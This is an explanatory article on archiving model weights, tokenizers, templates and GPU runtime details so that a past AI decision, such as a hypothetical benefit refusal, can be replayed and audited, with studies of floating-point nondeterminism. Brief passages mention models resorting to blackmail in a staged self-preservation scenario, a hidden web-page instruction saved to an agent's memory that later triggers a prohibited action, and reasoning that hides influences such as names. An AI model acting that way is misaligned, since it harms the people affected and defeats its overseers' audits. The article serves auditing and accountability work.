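# Archiving model weights and runtime environments so that past AI decisions can be replayed

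## What it takes to re-run a past AI decision

Replaying an AI decision means reconstructing it later, whether or not the model runs again. The central item to archive is the model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, define a trained model. Weights can't produce a decision on their own, so the archive must also include the text given to the model and the runtime environment. The runtime environment is all the underlying software and hardware that affects the output, such as the serving software and the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs).

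The practice is young, and Tonkin and Tourte (2024), in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, found few established best practices. They list the loss of particular versions of services and libraries as one obstacle to repeating earlier work, and they expect the problem to be most visible with proprietary models. Vale, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, worries about models that companies offer only as a hosted service, because once the company retires one, outsiders can't return to it for research or to hold anyone accountable.

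Suppose that in 2035 an AI agent, a language model that can call other programs, handles a disability benefit claim from someone with a back injury. The agent reads the application, looks up an earnings record, retrieves the eligibility rules and refuses the claim with a page of reasons. In 2050 an auditor must decide whether the refusal was sound.

The case goes somewhat beyond present practice, at least in the United States. A Department of Veterans Affairs official told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI only supports the work, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The same article mentions an inspector general's report on 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters that omitted findings in the claimant's favor. In June 2026, the Social Security Administration's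 chief AI officer said agents were ready for mission use and, in the same talk, called them nondeterministic (MeriTalk, *SSA AI Chief*).

### What a log settles and what it leaves open

The agency will probably have a log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early oversight proposal, describes activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs of an agent, as a way for investigators to trace harms. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a longer list, including the prompts, outside information the model received, its written reasoning, its actions and the timestamps.

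An auditor can learn a lot from the log. If the earnings figure belonged to another person, the auditor can find the error there and more or less end the audit. Redoing the claim doesn't require the old AI system either, since a human examiner can decide it afresh using the file and the rules of 2035. The model therefore needs to be run again only to answer questions about the system that made the decision.

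To check that a record matches the original system, developers commonly store a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that stores a hash of every prompt and response, and claims only that this trail proves what was sent and what came back. *Caleta* (2026) describes a layer of software for running models locally that checks the model file before starting. The paper labels the result "integrity only" and treats the execution records as unsigned evidence. A matching hash shows that the right file was on the disk, but not that the file produced the decision.

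The auditor also cannot tell from one log how often the system would have refused. Language models commonly pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same file might have ended in approval. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single written chain of reasoning is an inadequate basis for claims about what caused a model's answer. One of their tests is similar to the benefit claim. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a job candidate, and ran each prompt 100 times. They kept eight prompts for study because the answers varied, and on those the answer was yes 46% of the time on average. That figure does not describe a typical case, but for an applicant whose file is one where the answers vary this much, approval was roughly as likely as the refusal in the log.

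The auditor still needs to know whether changing one fact would have changed the result. In the same test, the researchers varied only the name on each résumé, using four names that suggested a man or a woman, Black or white, and generated 500 chains of reasoning for each combination of résumé and name. The names changed which considerations came up in the reasoning, but models almost never mention such an influence in what they write, as Macar and colleagues note. An auditor who finds nothing about ethnicity in the agent's stated reasons has therefore learned very little about whether it mattered. A stated reason can also have little influence. In a staged scenario where models resort to blackmail, removing sentences about self-preservation and regenerating the text had almost no effect on the outcome. The auditor can tell which reasons affected the decision only by running the model.

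### From request to decision

What the archive must hold follows from the way a language model turns a request into an output.

The agent's software starts with the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator, here the agency), the application, any earlier messages and descriptions of the available tools. A chat template, a short piece of code that usually comes with the model, joins these into one sequence, with markers showing where each part begins and who supplied it. The tokenizer then splits this text into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

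The inference engine, the software that loads the model and serves requests to it (vLLM is a widely used one), then passes the numbers through the layers of the network. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication by weights and the adding up of very long sums. At the end comes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. With zᵢ as the logit of token i and T as the temperature, a setting the operator chooses, the probability of token i is:

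p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

As a simplified example, suppose the model has only two possible next tokens, "refused" with a logit of 2.0 and "approved" with a logit of 1.5. The probability of refusal is 62% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at 0.5. At temperature zero, or greedy decoding, the engine always picks the token with the highest score, so the claim is always refused. At any other temperature, the engine picks a token using a random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed.

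The engine appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper on written reasoning, argues that reasoning step by step probably helps because output is fed back as input. This feedback also makes the output fragile. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr point out in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) that changing one token early can lead to a completely different text, and that hardware rounding or other requests the GPU was processing at the time can cause such a change. The text may turn toward approval or refusal hundreds of tokens before either word appears, for instance where the earnings record first comes up in the reasoning.

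An agent repeats these steps in a loop. Sometimes the model outputs a tool request in a fixed format, such as a request to look up earnings under a given claim number. The scaffolding, the code around the model that handles its inputs and outputs, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The template, tokenizer and engine then process the longer text. The agent may go through dozens of these rounds before it refuses a claim.

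### The inventory

Each of those steps depends on something that the agency or its supplier could lose.

| Item | What to keep | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as served | The files in the number format used in service, with any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model to a task) | Any chance of running the model; a copy in another format is in effect a slightly different model |
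| Architecture code | The program that defines the layers and their order | The means of using the weights, which are otherwise just arrays of numbers |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary and splitting rules, in the exact version | The right numbers for the same text |
| Chat template | The exact code, and any date or other value it inserted | The sequence the model received, even if every message survives |
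| System prompt | The full text in force that day | The ability to tell a fault in the agency's instructions from a fault in the model |
| Conversation and memory | All messages, summaries and stored notes, as they stood | Whatever earlier events contributed to the refusal |
| Retrieved documents | The passages supplied, in order | The rules and evidence the agent had, as opposed to those in the database now |
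| Tools | Versions, descriptions, calls and results | The earnings figure of 2035; the live service will have changed or closed |
| Scaffolding | The source code in the version that ran | How the system parsed outputs, trimmed text and turned words into an action |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature, other sampling rules, length limit, stop rules, seed | The odds of each token, and the particular draw |
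| Inference engine | Version, settings and state of its caches | The order and method of the calculations |
| Libraries | Versions of the mathematical and GPU libraries | The particular routines behind each calculation |
| Driver | Version | A working link between those libraries and the GPU |
| GPU type and count | Exact model, number, and how they shared the work | The rounding behavior of the original machine |
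| Batch | How many requests ran together at each step, and their lengths | The last bits of the logits, which sometimes tip a close choice |

Published lists differ on how much must be recorded to replay a decision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) gives the fullest list, which even includes the order in which requests arrived and the contents of the engine's caches. Verma considers these fields necessary but says they don't guarantee an identical result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists only five items besides the input and settings such as temperature: the GPU model, the exact weights in their deployed format, the way the work was split across GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at every step. In Cankaya's experiments, the number and shape of neighboring requests affected the result, but their content never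 did. If that holds for the 2035 system, it would help protect privacy, because the agency could archive one claimant's case without also keeping the files of everyone whose claims shared the GPU.

Even the more obvious-looking items in the upper half of the table are easy to get wrong. "Weights as served" is in the table because developers often publish a model in one number format and operators run it in another. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark.

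Some chat templates insert today's date, and the operator may never notice. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies this hidden date as a separate source of variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) encountered it while comparing GPUs in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. When a test of a Llama model ran over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave diverging outputs that would otherwise have matched. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), every alternative date tried changed at least 81% of outputs for two of the models, though the changed answers were not necessarily worse. An auditor who replays a 2035 decision in 2050 and lets the template fill in the current date is therefore giving the model a different input from the original.

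A missing length limit can affect a replay more than a missing date. Verma ran one model on one set of mathematics problems and changed only the maximum number of tokens it could produce. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the short limit cut off nearly every answer. The seed gets more attention than it deserves, because it fixes the random draws but doesn't prevent differences in the calculations that precede them.

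Pape and colleagues changed only the inference engine, keeping the weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware constant, and found that one model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by as much as 16.6 percentage points. Part of this variation came from default settings that differ between engines and that a user can correct, which is a reason to archive the settings along with the version number.

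Real records already come fairly close to what the table lists. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation with 262,563 decision points that called a model, specifies the exact snapshot of the weights, the tokenizer and template from that snapshot, BF16 format, eight H100 GPUs each running its own copy of the model, temperature zero, an engine seed of 0 and a maximum of 16 concurrent requests per copy. Cankaya's list, however, calls for the number of requests that actually shared each step, which can be lower than the maximum. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) reports rebuilding its old prompts from templates and getting matching hashes. But the source code was not archived for every past run, so no single version of the code accounts for all the paper's results.

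The items also differ in how often someone has to save them. One copy of the weights, code and libraries can serve millions of decisions made with the same version of the system. These files are large: at two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. The conversation, tool results and batch sizes must be saved for each decision, but they are small. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the audit records for a run with a thousand recorded steps at about half a megabyte, excluding the stored content they point to. In many deployments, different organizations hold these two groups of items. If an agency rents its model from a company, it can save every prompt and response but may never have the weights, so replay depends on the company's promise to retain them.

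### Three kinds of replay

Recorded playback means reading back the stored model and tool responses in order without running the model, so it needs no weights or GPU. The auditor can follow the case step by step and rerun the scaffolding with the stored responses. This could show, for example, that the model wrote "refer to an examiner" and a parsing error turned this into a refusal. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested a similar method on a system that develops trading strategies, rerunning the checks and backtests but reusing the model's saved proposal. All 44 runs replayed when the records were organized by stage and linked to each other, but none did when the same files were unorganized. The auditor in that test was a language model with a fixed number of lookups, so a patient human might do better with a messy archive, but probably not across thousands of cases.

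Playback cannot show how the model would respond to a changed input. Once the auditor corrects the earnings figure, the stored response is out of date because it was based on the old figure. The archive behind *When Evidence Changes* (2026), a study of memory in medical agents, has the same limit. Outsiders can reconstruct the reported results from it, but a fresh run would also need the source code, the weights, the engine, a GPU and the original data tables.

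Exact re-execution means running the archived model on the same input and getting the same output bit for bit. It is the strongest check on whether the record matches what the system produced, since a forged or edited refusal would be very unlikely to match unless it was very short. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the log may be false or some item in the table may be wrong. A detailed inventory helps in that case because the auditor can go through the differences one at a time.

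Verma assigns forensic audits to this kind of replay, which seems right for checking a record's authenticity but is not enough for the other open questions. If the agent sampled its tokens at random, reproducing the refusal exactly only repeats one draw and does not show how often the claimant would have won. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so the auditor can change one fact, run the model once, and see what the system would have decided. Even then, a flipped result needs a control. *Dating the Model* cites earlier findings that trivial changes to spacing or separators can substantially shift a model's performance, so the auditor should also make some changes that ought not to matter and check whether the system still refuses the claim.

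Statistical re-execution means running the archived model again and testing whether the logged output is one it would plausibly give. Repeated runs also give an estimate of the refusal rate. If 120 out of 200 runs end in refusal, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. Comparing two versions of the file takes more runs. To detect a difference of five percentage points around that rate, at the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, the auditor needs about 1,500 runs of each version. Statistical re-execution requires the weights and the full input, but not the original GPU and batch, provided that the substitutes do not change the probabilities of the outputs. Given the results of Pape and colleagues, the auditor should not assume that every engine is suitable. This kind of replay is also weaker evidence that the logged output is authentic, because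 a forger with access to the model could run it until it produced a convenient refusal, which would pass as plausible.

Ezell and colleagues accept that not every incident will justify giving investigators access to the model, but they say that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and runtime environment. It makes sense for the 2050 auditor to start with playback, and they may be able to stop there if it reveals an obvious error in the file.

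### Systems that change after deployment

A decision from 2035 is harder to replay if the system that made it kept changing. The agency might have retrained its agent every month on recent cases, or the agent might have kept notes from one claim and used them in the next. The archive then needs a snapshot from the moment of the decision, because a copy from the week before is a different system.

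An agent's decision can depend on memory saved in an earlier session. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a failure in which an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and saves part of the page to memory. A later session retrieves the note and takes a prohibited action. A log of the later session alone would show the strange note but not where it came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, makes the general point that an audit can inspect only the current state if nobody recorded the history. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents, recommends a tamper-resistant record of changes to memory and warns that manipulated context may be gone by the time anyone looks.

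For notes and documents, the operator can store either a full copy at each decision or one starting copy and an ordered list of every edit, since applying the same edits to the same text always gives the same result. The second option is harder with weights. Cankaya points out that training code can add numbers in an order that depends on hardware timing, so repeating the training on the same data may not produce the same weights. Deterministic training methods exist, and Cankaya reports that developers of frontier models already prefer them. An operator who has not used them should save the weights after every update. If the updates change only an adapter, the operator can store one copy of the base model and a small adapter file for each month.

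## Theory: why the same model and input can give different outputs

A language model at temperature zero is a fixed formula, but running it twice on the same input often gives different outputs. This happens because the computer rounds after almost every addition, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Each result is fully determined by the hardware, the software and the other work the GPU was doing, but logs seldom record all of these.

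### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that holds the significant digits. The 16-bit format FP16 has ten fraction bits. Near its largest value, 65,504, this leaves a gap of 32 between neighboring numbers. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, use that gap to show that floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms affects the total. Take a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1:

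(a + b) + c = (65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65503. FP16 has no such number, so the computer rounds it to −65504 and the 1 disappears.

The order of addition can also change the total when the numbers are smaller. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, which has only seven fraction bits. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again. The 32-bit format FP32, with 23 fraction bits, gives the same total both ways in this case. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bits in both formats.

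### How a GPU adds up a long sum

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of dot products, in which the GPU multiplies pairs of numbers, often thousands of them, and adds up the products. It does this by running a GPU kernel, a small program for one operation such as a matrix multiplication. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes each sum as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and every addition joining two branches. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, which can form a chain seven steps long or a balanced tree three steps deep. GPUs tend to use shallower trees because separate branches can run at the same time.

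Here are two trees for adding the same eight numbers, a₀ to a₇. In the first, one thread (a single stream of instructions) adds a₀ to a₃ in order, another adds a₄ to a₇, and a final addition joins the two subtotals. In the second, one thread adds the even-numbered terms, another adds the odd-numbered terms, and a final addition joins the subtotals. Let a₀ be 65504, a₁ be 1, a₂ be −65504 and the rest be zero, with rounding to FP16 after each addition. In the first tree, 65504 + 1 rounds to 65504, so adding −65504 gives 0, and the total is 0. In the second tree, 65504 and −65504 cancel in one thread and the other thread's subtotal is 1, so the total is 1.

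Real kernels usually keep their running totals in FP32, so the differences are much smaller, but there can be many of them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and summed them in each order. The exact total was zero, but the computer returned 102 different totals, all tiny.

Several choices can change the tree. One is tile size, the size of the blocks into which a kernel divides a matrix. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2025) lists it as a cause, but later measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that its effect depends on the operation. In a plain matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's GB300, 6,304 configurations of one kernel all gave the same bits. The tiles there determine which part of the chip computes each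 output, and each output has its own running total. The number of products that a single hardware instruction combines before rounding matters more. In attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, tile size can affect the result because the kernel rescales its running totals at every block boundary. One attention kernel gave 266 different results across 2,720 configurations.

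A kernel may also split each sum across several cores and add the subtotals afterwards, a method called split-K. This helps when a matrix has few rows and so produces too few output tiles to keep the whole GPU busy. Yang and colleagues found that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, split one sum of 576 products into three parts of 192.

The number of GPUs matters when they share the work by tensor parallelism, which spreads each weight matrix over several GPUs. Zhang and colleagues explain that some layers divide the outputs, so that each GPU still computes complete sums and the order stays the same. Other layers divide the sums themselves. With input X and weights W cut into C pieces for C GPUs, the result is:

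XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

When a sum is split across GPUs, each GPU adds up its own share, and an operation called an all-reduce combines the subtotals. A sum of 4,096 products becomes two subtotals of 2,048 on two GPUs, or four subtotals of 1,024 on four. Placing different layers on different GPUs instead doesn't change any of the sums.

Batch size is the hardest of these to reconstruct. An inference engine handles many requests together, and each adds rows to the matrices. The library picks a kernel partly by the number of rows, so the numbers for the same request can be added in a different order when the server is busier. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The results for the shared row differed by up to 1,669. The example is extreme, with individual products ranging from about minus one million to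 one million, but repeating the test gives the same difference every time. An auditor who runs one request alone may even use different circuits, because the fastest kernels for a batch size of one usually avoid tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix-multiplication units.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. Most common kernels are not batch-invariant, but *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the values in neighboring requests don't enter a request's own sums. This fits Cankaya's finding that the number and shape of neighboring requests mattered but their content didn't.

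Caches can also change the order of additions. Thinking Machines explains that some attention kernels process cached and new tokens separately. If such a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and 80 of a request's 128 tokens are already cached, it uses three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48, instead of the four it would use without the cache. Verma found that reusing a cached opening changed the generated text substantially, with no consistent net loss of accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. A benefits agency that puts the same system prompt before every claim would probably use such a cache all day, while an auditor's newly started engine would have an empty one.

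### The dispute over the cause

Until 2025, the usual explanation was that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues give a version of it, describing the order of a sum as "determined by thread scheduling". The developer Simon Willison had believed it too, but in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post about the Thinking Machines article of the same name, he calls the article's case against this explanation convincing.

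The usual explanation relies on an operation called an atomic add. Each core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every subtotal is counted, but not the order in which they are added. One NVIDIA library offers this kind of unordered sum as its fastest option, but by default it adds in a fixed tree order, which gives the same bits on every run on the same GPU.

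Thinking Machines argues that the typical forward pass, the computation that takes a model from its input to the next token's scores, contains no atomic adds. To check this, Horace He ran one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. On this account, the server as a whole is deterministic, in that the same set of requests, processed together, always gives the same outputs. But a user cannot see or control the other requests. As the load varies, the batch size changes, which changes the order in which the GPU adds up each sum (the reduction order).

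Suppose an auditor repeatedly runs one old request alone on an otherwise idle machine at temperature zero. If thread timing causes the variation, the runs should sometimes disagree with each other. If server load causes it, the runs should all agree, but they may all differ from the log because the original request shared its batch with others. The auditor could then get 100 identical approvals for a claim that was refused according to the log. Those runs would amount to a single observation at the wrong batch size, so they would not be strong evidence that the log is false.

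Later work mostly supports Thinking Machines. Gond and colleagues also report that the kernels in a forward pass don't use atomic additions, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on generating GPU kernels automatically, calls them uncommon there. Thinking Machines' best-known experiment is less decisive on this point. A large Qwen model was asked the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, the replacement kernel for matrix multiplication also avoids splitting sums, so it would also have removed any race between threads in the original kernel.

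The load explanation has exceptions. Cooper and colleagues describe the classic form of split-K as merging its subtotals with atomic adds, which is the race that the older account describes. Zhang and colleagues say all-reduce operations are often nondeterministic, and the Thinking Machines article does not cover sums across GPUs. The load explanation is therefore probably right for a common engine on one GPU, but less certain for a large model spread over eight GPUs.

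Timing can also affect outputs, which neither account covers. Some software uses an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated an identical search on the same GPU, the choice changed for one of nine matrix shapes because candidates with nearly equal speeds switched rank. An engine that tunes itself at startup could therefore give consistent answers until someone restarts it. The auditor can avoid this only if the operator saved the autotuner's choices.

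### What changes between machines

Even with the original batch size, a different GPU model can change the result, because libraries choose kernels based on the hardware as well as the shape of the matrices. Cooper and colleagues ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications through cuBLAS on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. None of the multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPUs. The A100 and H100 matched on three of the seven, which the researchers attribute to cuBLAS happening to pick the same kernel on both. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most a few millionths of the output's scale.

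In *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user quotes the cuBLAS documentation. NVIDIA guaranteed identical bits for a given version of the toolkit on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processor groups, but not across versions. PyTorch, a software framework on which many models run, likewise doesn't guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026).

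A library update can also change a result by fixing or introducing a bug. Yang and colleagues found that on a GB300, version 13.1 of cuBLAS returned 8,640 for a sum of 8,648 ones because it dropped the last eight terms. Version 12.8.5 returned the correct sum. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never reaches the faulty routine on its own, so few models are likely to have been affected. An exact replay of an affected model would have to reproduce the wrong total.

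Tensor cores are a separate problem because NVIDIA doesn't publish how they round internally, and the details differ between generations. Badash and colleagues give the example of a four-term FP16 dot product of [65504, 1, −65504, 1] and [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001], whose exact answer is about 0.002. The A100's tensor cores return 0.0020, and the L40S's return 0. Keeping the software unchanged can't remove this difference, because it comes from the circuits.

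Some kernels also depend on the driver, the software that connects programs to the GPU. Developers can ship a kernel as machine code for particular GPUs, as PTX (an intermediate language) or as both. According to NVIDIA, the driver includes the compiler that turns PTX into machine code while the program runs. Upgrading the driver invalidates its cache of compiled kernels, so the new driver compiles them again. Yang and colleagues warn that this can change the output bits even though the program hasn't changed. The risk applies only to kernels that weren't shipped with machine code for the GPU in use. An auditor who runs a program from 2035 on a newer GPU would probably face this risk, if the old PTX still compiles at all.

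### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. One of the Qwen3 models, for example, has 128 experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones. When two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, so different weights process the token. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that, near such a tie, an ordinary floating-point engine may select different experts on different runs or machines. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) also says that routing amplifies small numerical differences.

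How much this affects the final text is less clear. Verma found that the mixture-of-experts models varied more with the batch than the others did, but didn't log which experts the router chose and so can't confirm that routing was the reason. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that the smallest rounding differences flipped nearly tied choices, though during training and not in a deployed model. Models with more, smaller experts had less reproducible routing, but their outputs drifted no further apart.

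Routing may also weaken the privacy advantage suggested by Cankaya's results. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, notes that some systems limit how many tokens each expert can accept from a batch. A claimant's token may then go to a different expert because other people's tokens have filled the preferred one. For such a system, the archive would need the other requests in the batch, or at least a record of which experts handled each token.

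### Why a fixed seed does not help

At temperature zero the engine picks tokens without random numbers, so the seed makes no difference. At higher temperatures a fixed seed repeats the random draws, but the engine compares each draw with probabilities that may have changed slightly. In the earlier two-token example, the probability of refusal at a temperature of 1 was 0.62246 (rounded to 62%). If the engine refuses the claim whenever the random number is below that value, a draw of 0.62230 leads to refusal. But if rounding lowers the logit for "refused" by just 0.001, the probability falls to 0.62222, and the engine approves the claim with the same draw. Few draws land that close to a boundary, but a long response involves thousands of draws. Yuan and colleagues add that changes in the order of computation can also alter the sequence of random numbers, even with the same seed.

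### How one token changes the rest

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. In greedy decoding, they change a token only when they reverse the order of the two highest logits, which requires the decision margin (the gap between those logits) to be small. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a BF16 test with two system configurations. Under one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

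Because the engine feeds each token back in, one changed token alters the input to every later step. Two runs differ only by rounding error until that token, but afterwards even perfect arithmetic would not make their outputs match again. In Thinking Machines' 1,000 runs of a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The most common complete 1,000-token answer appeared only 78 times.

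Gond and colleagues measured the same effect by running 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each. In the runs they plotted, the two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, most requests had close to zero matching tokens before the next difference.

An agent's replay can diverge further, because a changed token may alter a tool request and retrieve a different document. The first token that differs from the log is therefore the auditor's best evidence of why a replay failed. If the model's two leading candidates for that token were almost tied, rounding is a plausible explanation. If the model strongly preferred a token other than the logged one, the auditor has reason to suspect the log or the archived files. The number of later mismatches is weak evidence of the cause, since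 a tiny rounding error and a forged sentence can both be followed by completely different text.

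## Controlled tests: how far outputs diverge between machines

Several groups have measured how often rounding differences change a model's output by running the same model on the same prompts, at temperature zero, on machines that differ in known ways. With BF16, a common format for serving models, the texts usually differ somewhere, often within the first hundred or so tokens. The final answers differ less often, but in some tests still often enough to affect an audit.

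### Twelve configurations of the same model

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered the same problems in 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The researchers ran every configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32, using vLLM as the inference engine. The table gives the standard deviations of accuracy (in percentage points) and output length (in tokens) across the 12 configurations for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

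| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

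The "up to 9% variation" in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation, and the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. For 12 values to have a standard deviation of 9.15, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart, which on this set means at least six of the 30 problems. But each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the BF16 spread was only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

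Accuracy can stay almost the same while the text changes for most problems. On MATH500 in BF16, 78% to 100% of problems, depending on the model, had at least two different outputs among the 12. The first difference came on average between tokens 38 and 104. FP32 reduced the share of problems with differing outputs to between 2% and 9%, but helped less with long outputs. On the hardest set of programming problems, the two reasoning models still gave differing outputs for 24% and 30% of problems in FP32, so the zeros in the table don't hold for every task.

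Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens at random, at a temperature of 0.7, and averaged accuracy over 64 runs on the AIME problems. In BF16, this average had a standard deviation of less than one point across six configurations, which differed in batch size and GPU count but not in GPU type. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to estimate a refusal rate from many runs and doesn't need to reproduce the original text.

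### Changing only the GPU

An auditor in 2050 might match the original batch size and GPU count but have a different type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues tested this case on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using one GPU at a time, a batch size of 32 and identical software. Three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights answered four sets of mathematics and science questions. Without any remedy, the token streams for 31% to 100% of problems (median about 85%) differed between at least two of the GPUs. The first difference appeared early, on average 65 to 208 tokens into the output.

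A single replay would probably fail somewhat less often than this. The researchers tested each problem on three pairs of GPUs with three seeds, and counted it as divergent if they found even one mismatch. They say the rate for individual GPU pairs is lower. They also compared runs on the same GPU that differed only in the seed, and up to 25% of those pairs of runs had different outputs. The seed has no direct effect at temperature zero, so they attribute these differences to changes in batch composition.

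On a shared server, batching can have a larger effect. In Thinking Machines' 1,000 Feynman runs, no answer appeared more than 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match at most about 8% of the time. Much shorter outputs also diverge. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), processing prompts in batches of four changed 69% of 150 BF16 outputs within 128 tokens, with a median first difference at token 44.

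The evidence on FP32 is less consistent. Both of the larger studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH500. Yuan and colleagues found FP32 differences on 6% of problems, while Cooper and colleagues found them on 0.4% using LayerCast, a method that stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. The results probably differ mainly because Yuan and colleagues also changed the GPU count and batch size, which gave the outputs more chances to diverge.

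### Predicting how often a token changes

Cooper and colleagues explain these rates by comparing the decision margin with the hardware shift, the amount that margin changes on another GPU. They measure both in nats, as differences between logits. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is g nats higher than another's is e^g times as probable. In the earlier near-tie between "know" and "have" from Yuan and colleagues, the margin was ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125 nats. The other configuration gave the two words almost equal probabilities, so the shift was also about 0.125 nats.

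Most margins are far too large for rounding to matter. Over 2.6 million token positions, the median was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, and at 4 nats the leading token is already 55 times as probable as the next. However, about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and roughly one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. Close to zero, the share of positions with a margin g below some small value x is roughly proportional to x:

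P(g < x) ≈ ρx

The density ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat in these models.

A token flips, meaning that another token overtakes it, when the shift is larger than the margin and goes against the leading token. The formula assumes that the shift is equally likely to go either way. With Δ as the shift, the probability of a flip at one position, averaged over the shifts that occur, is:

p = ½ × P(g < |Δ|)

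An output of L tokens stays the same only if none of them flips, so the probability that it changes somewhere is:

1 − (1 − p)^L

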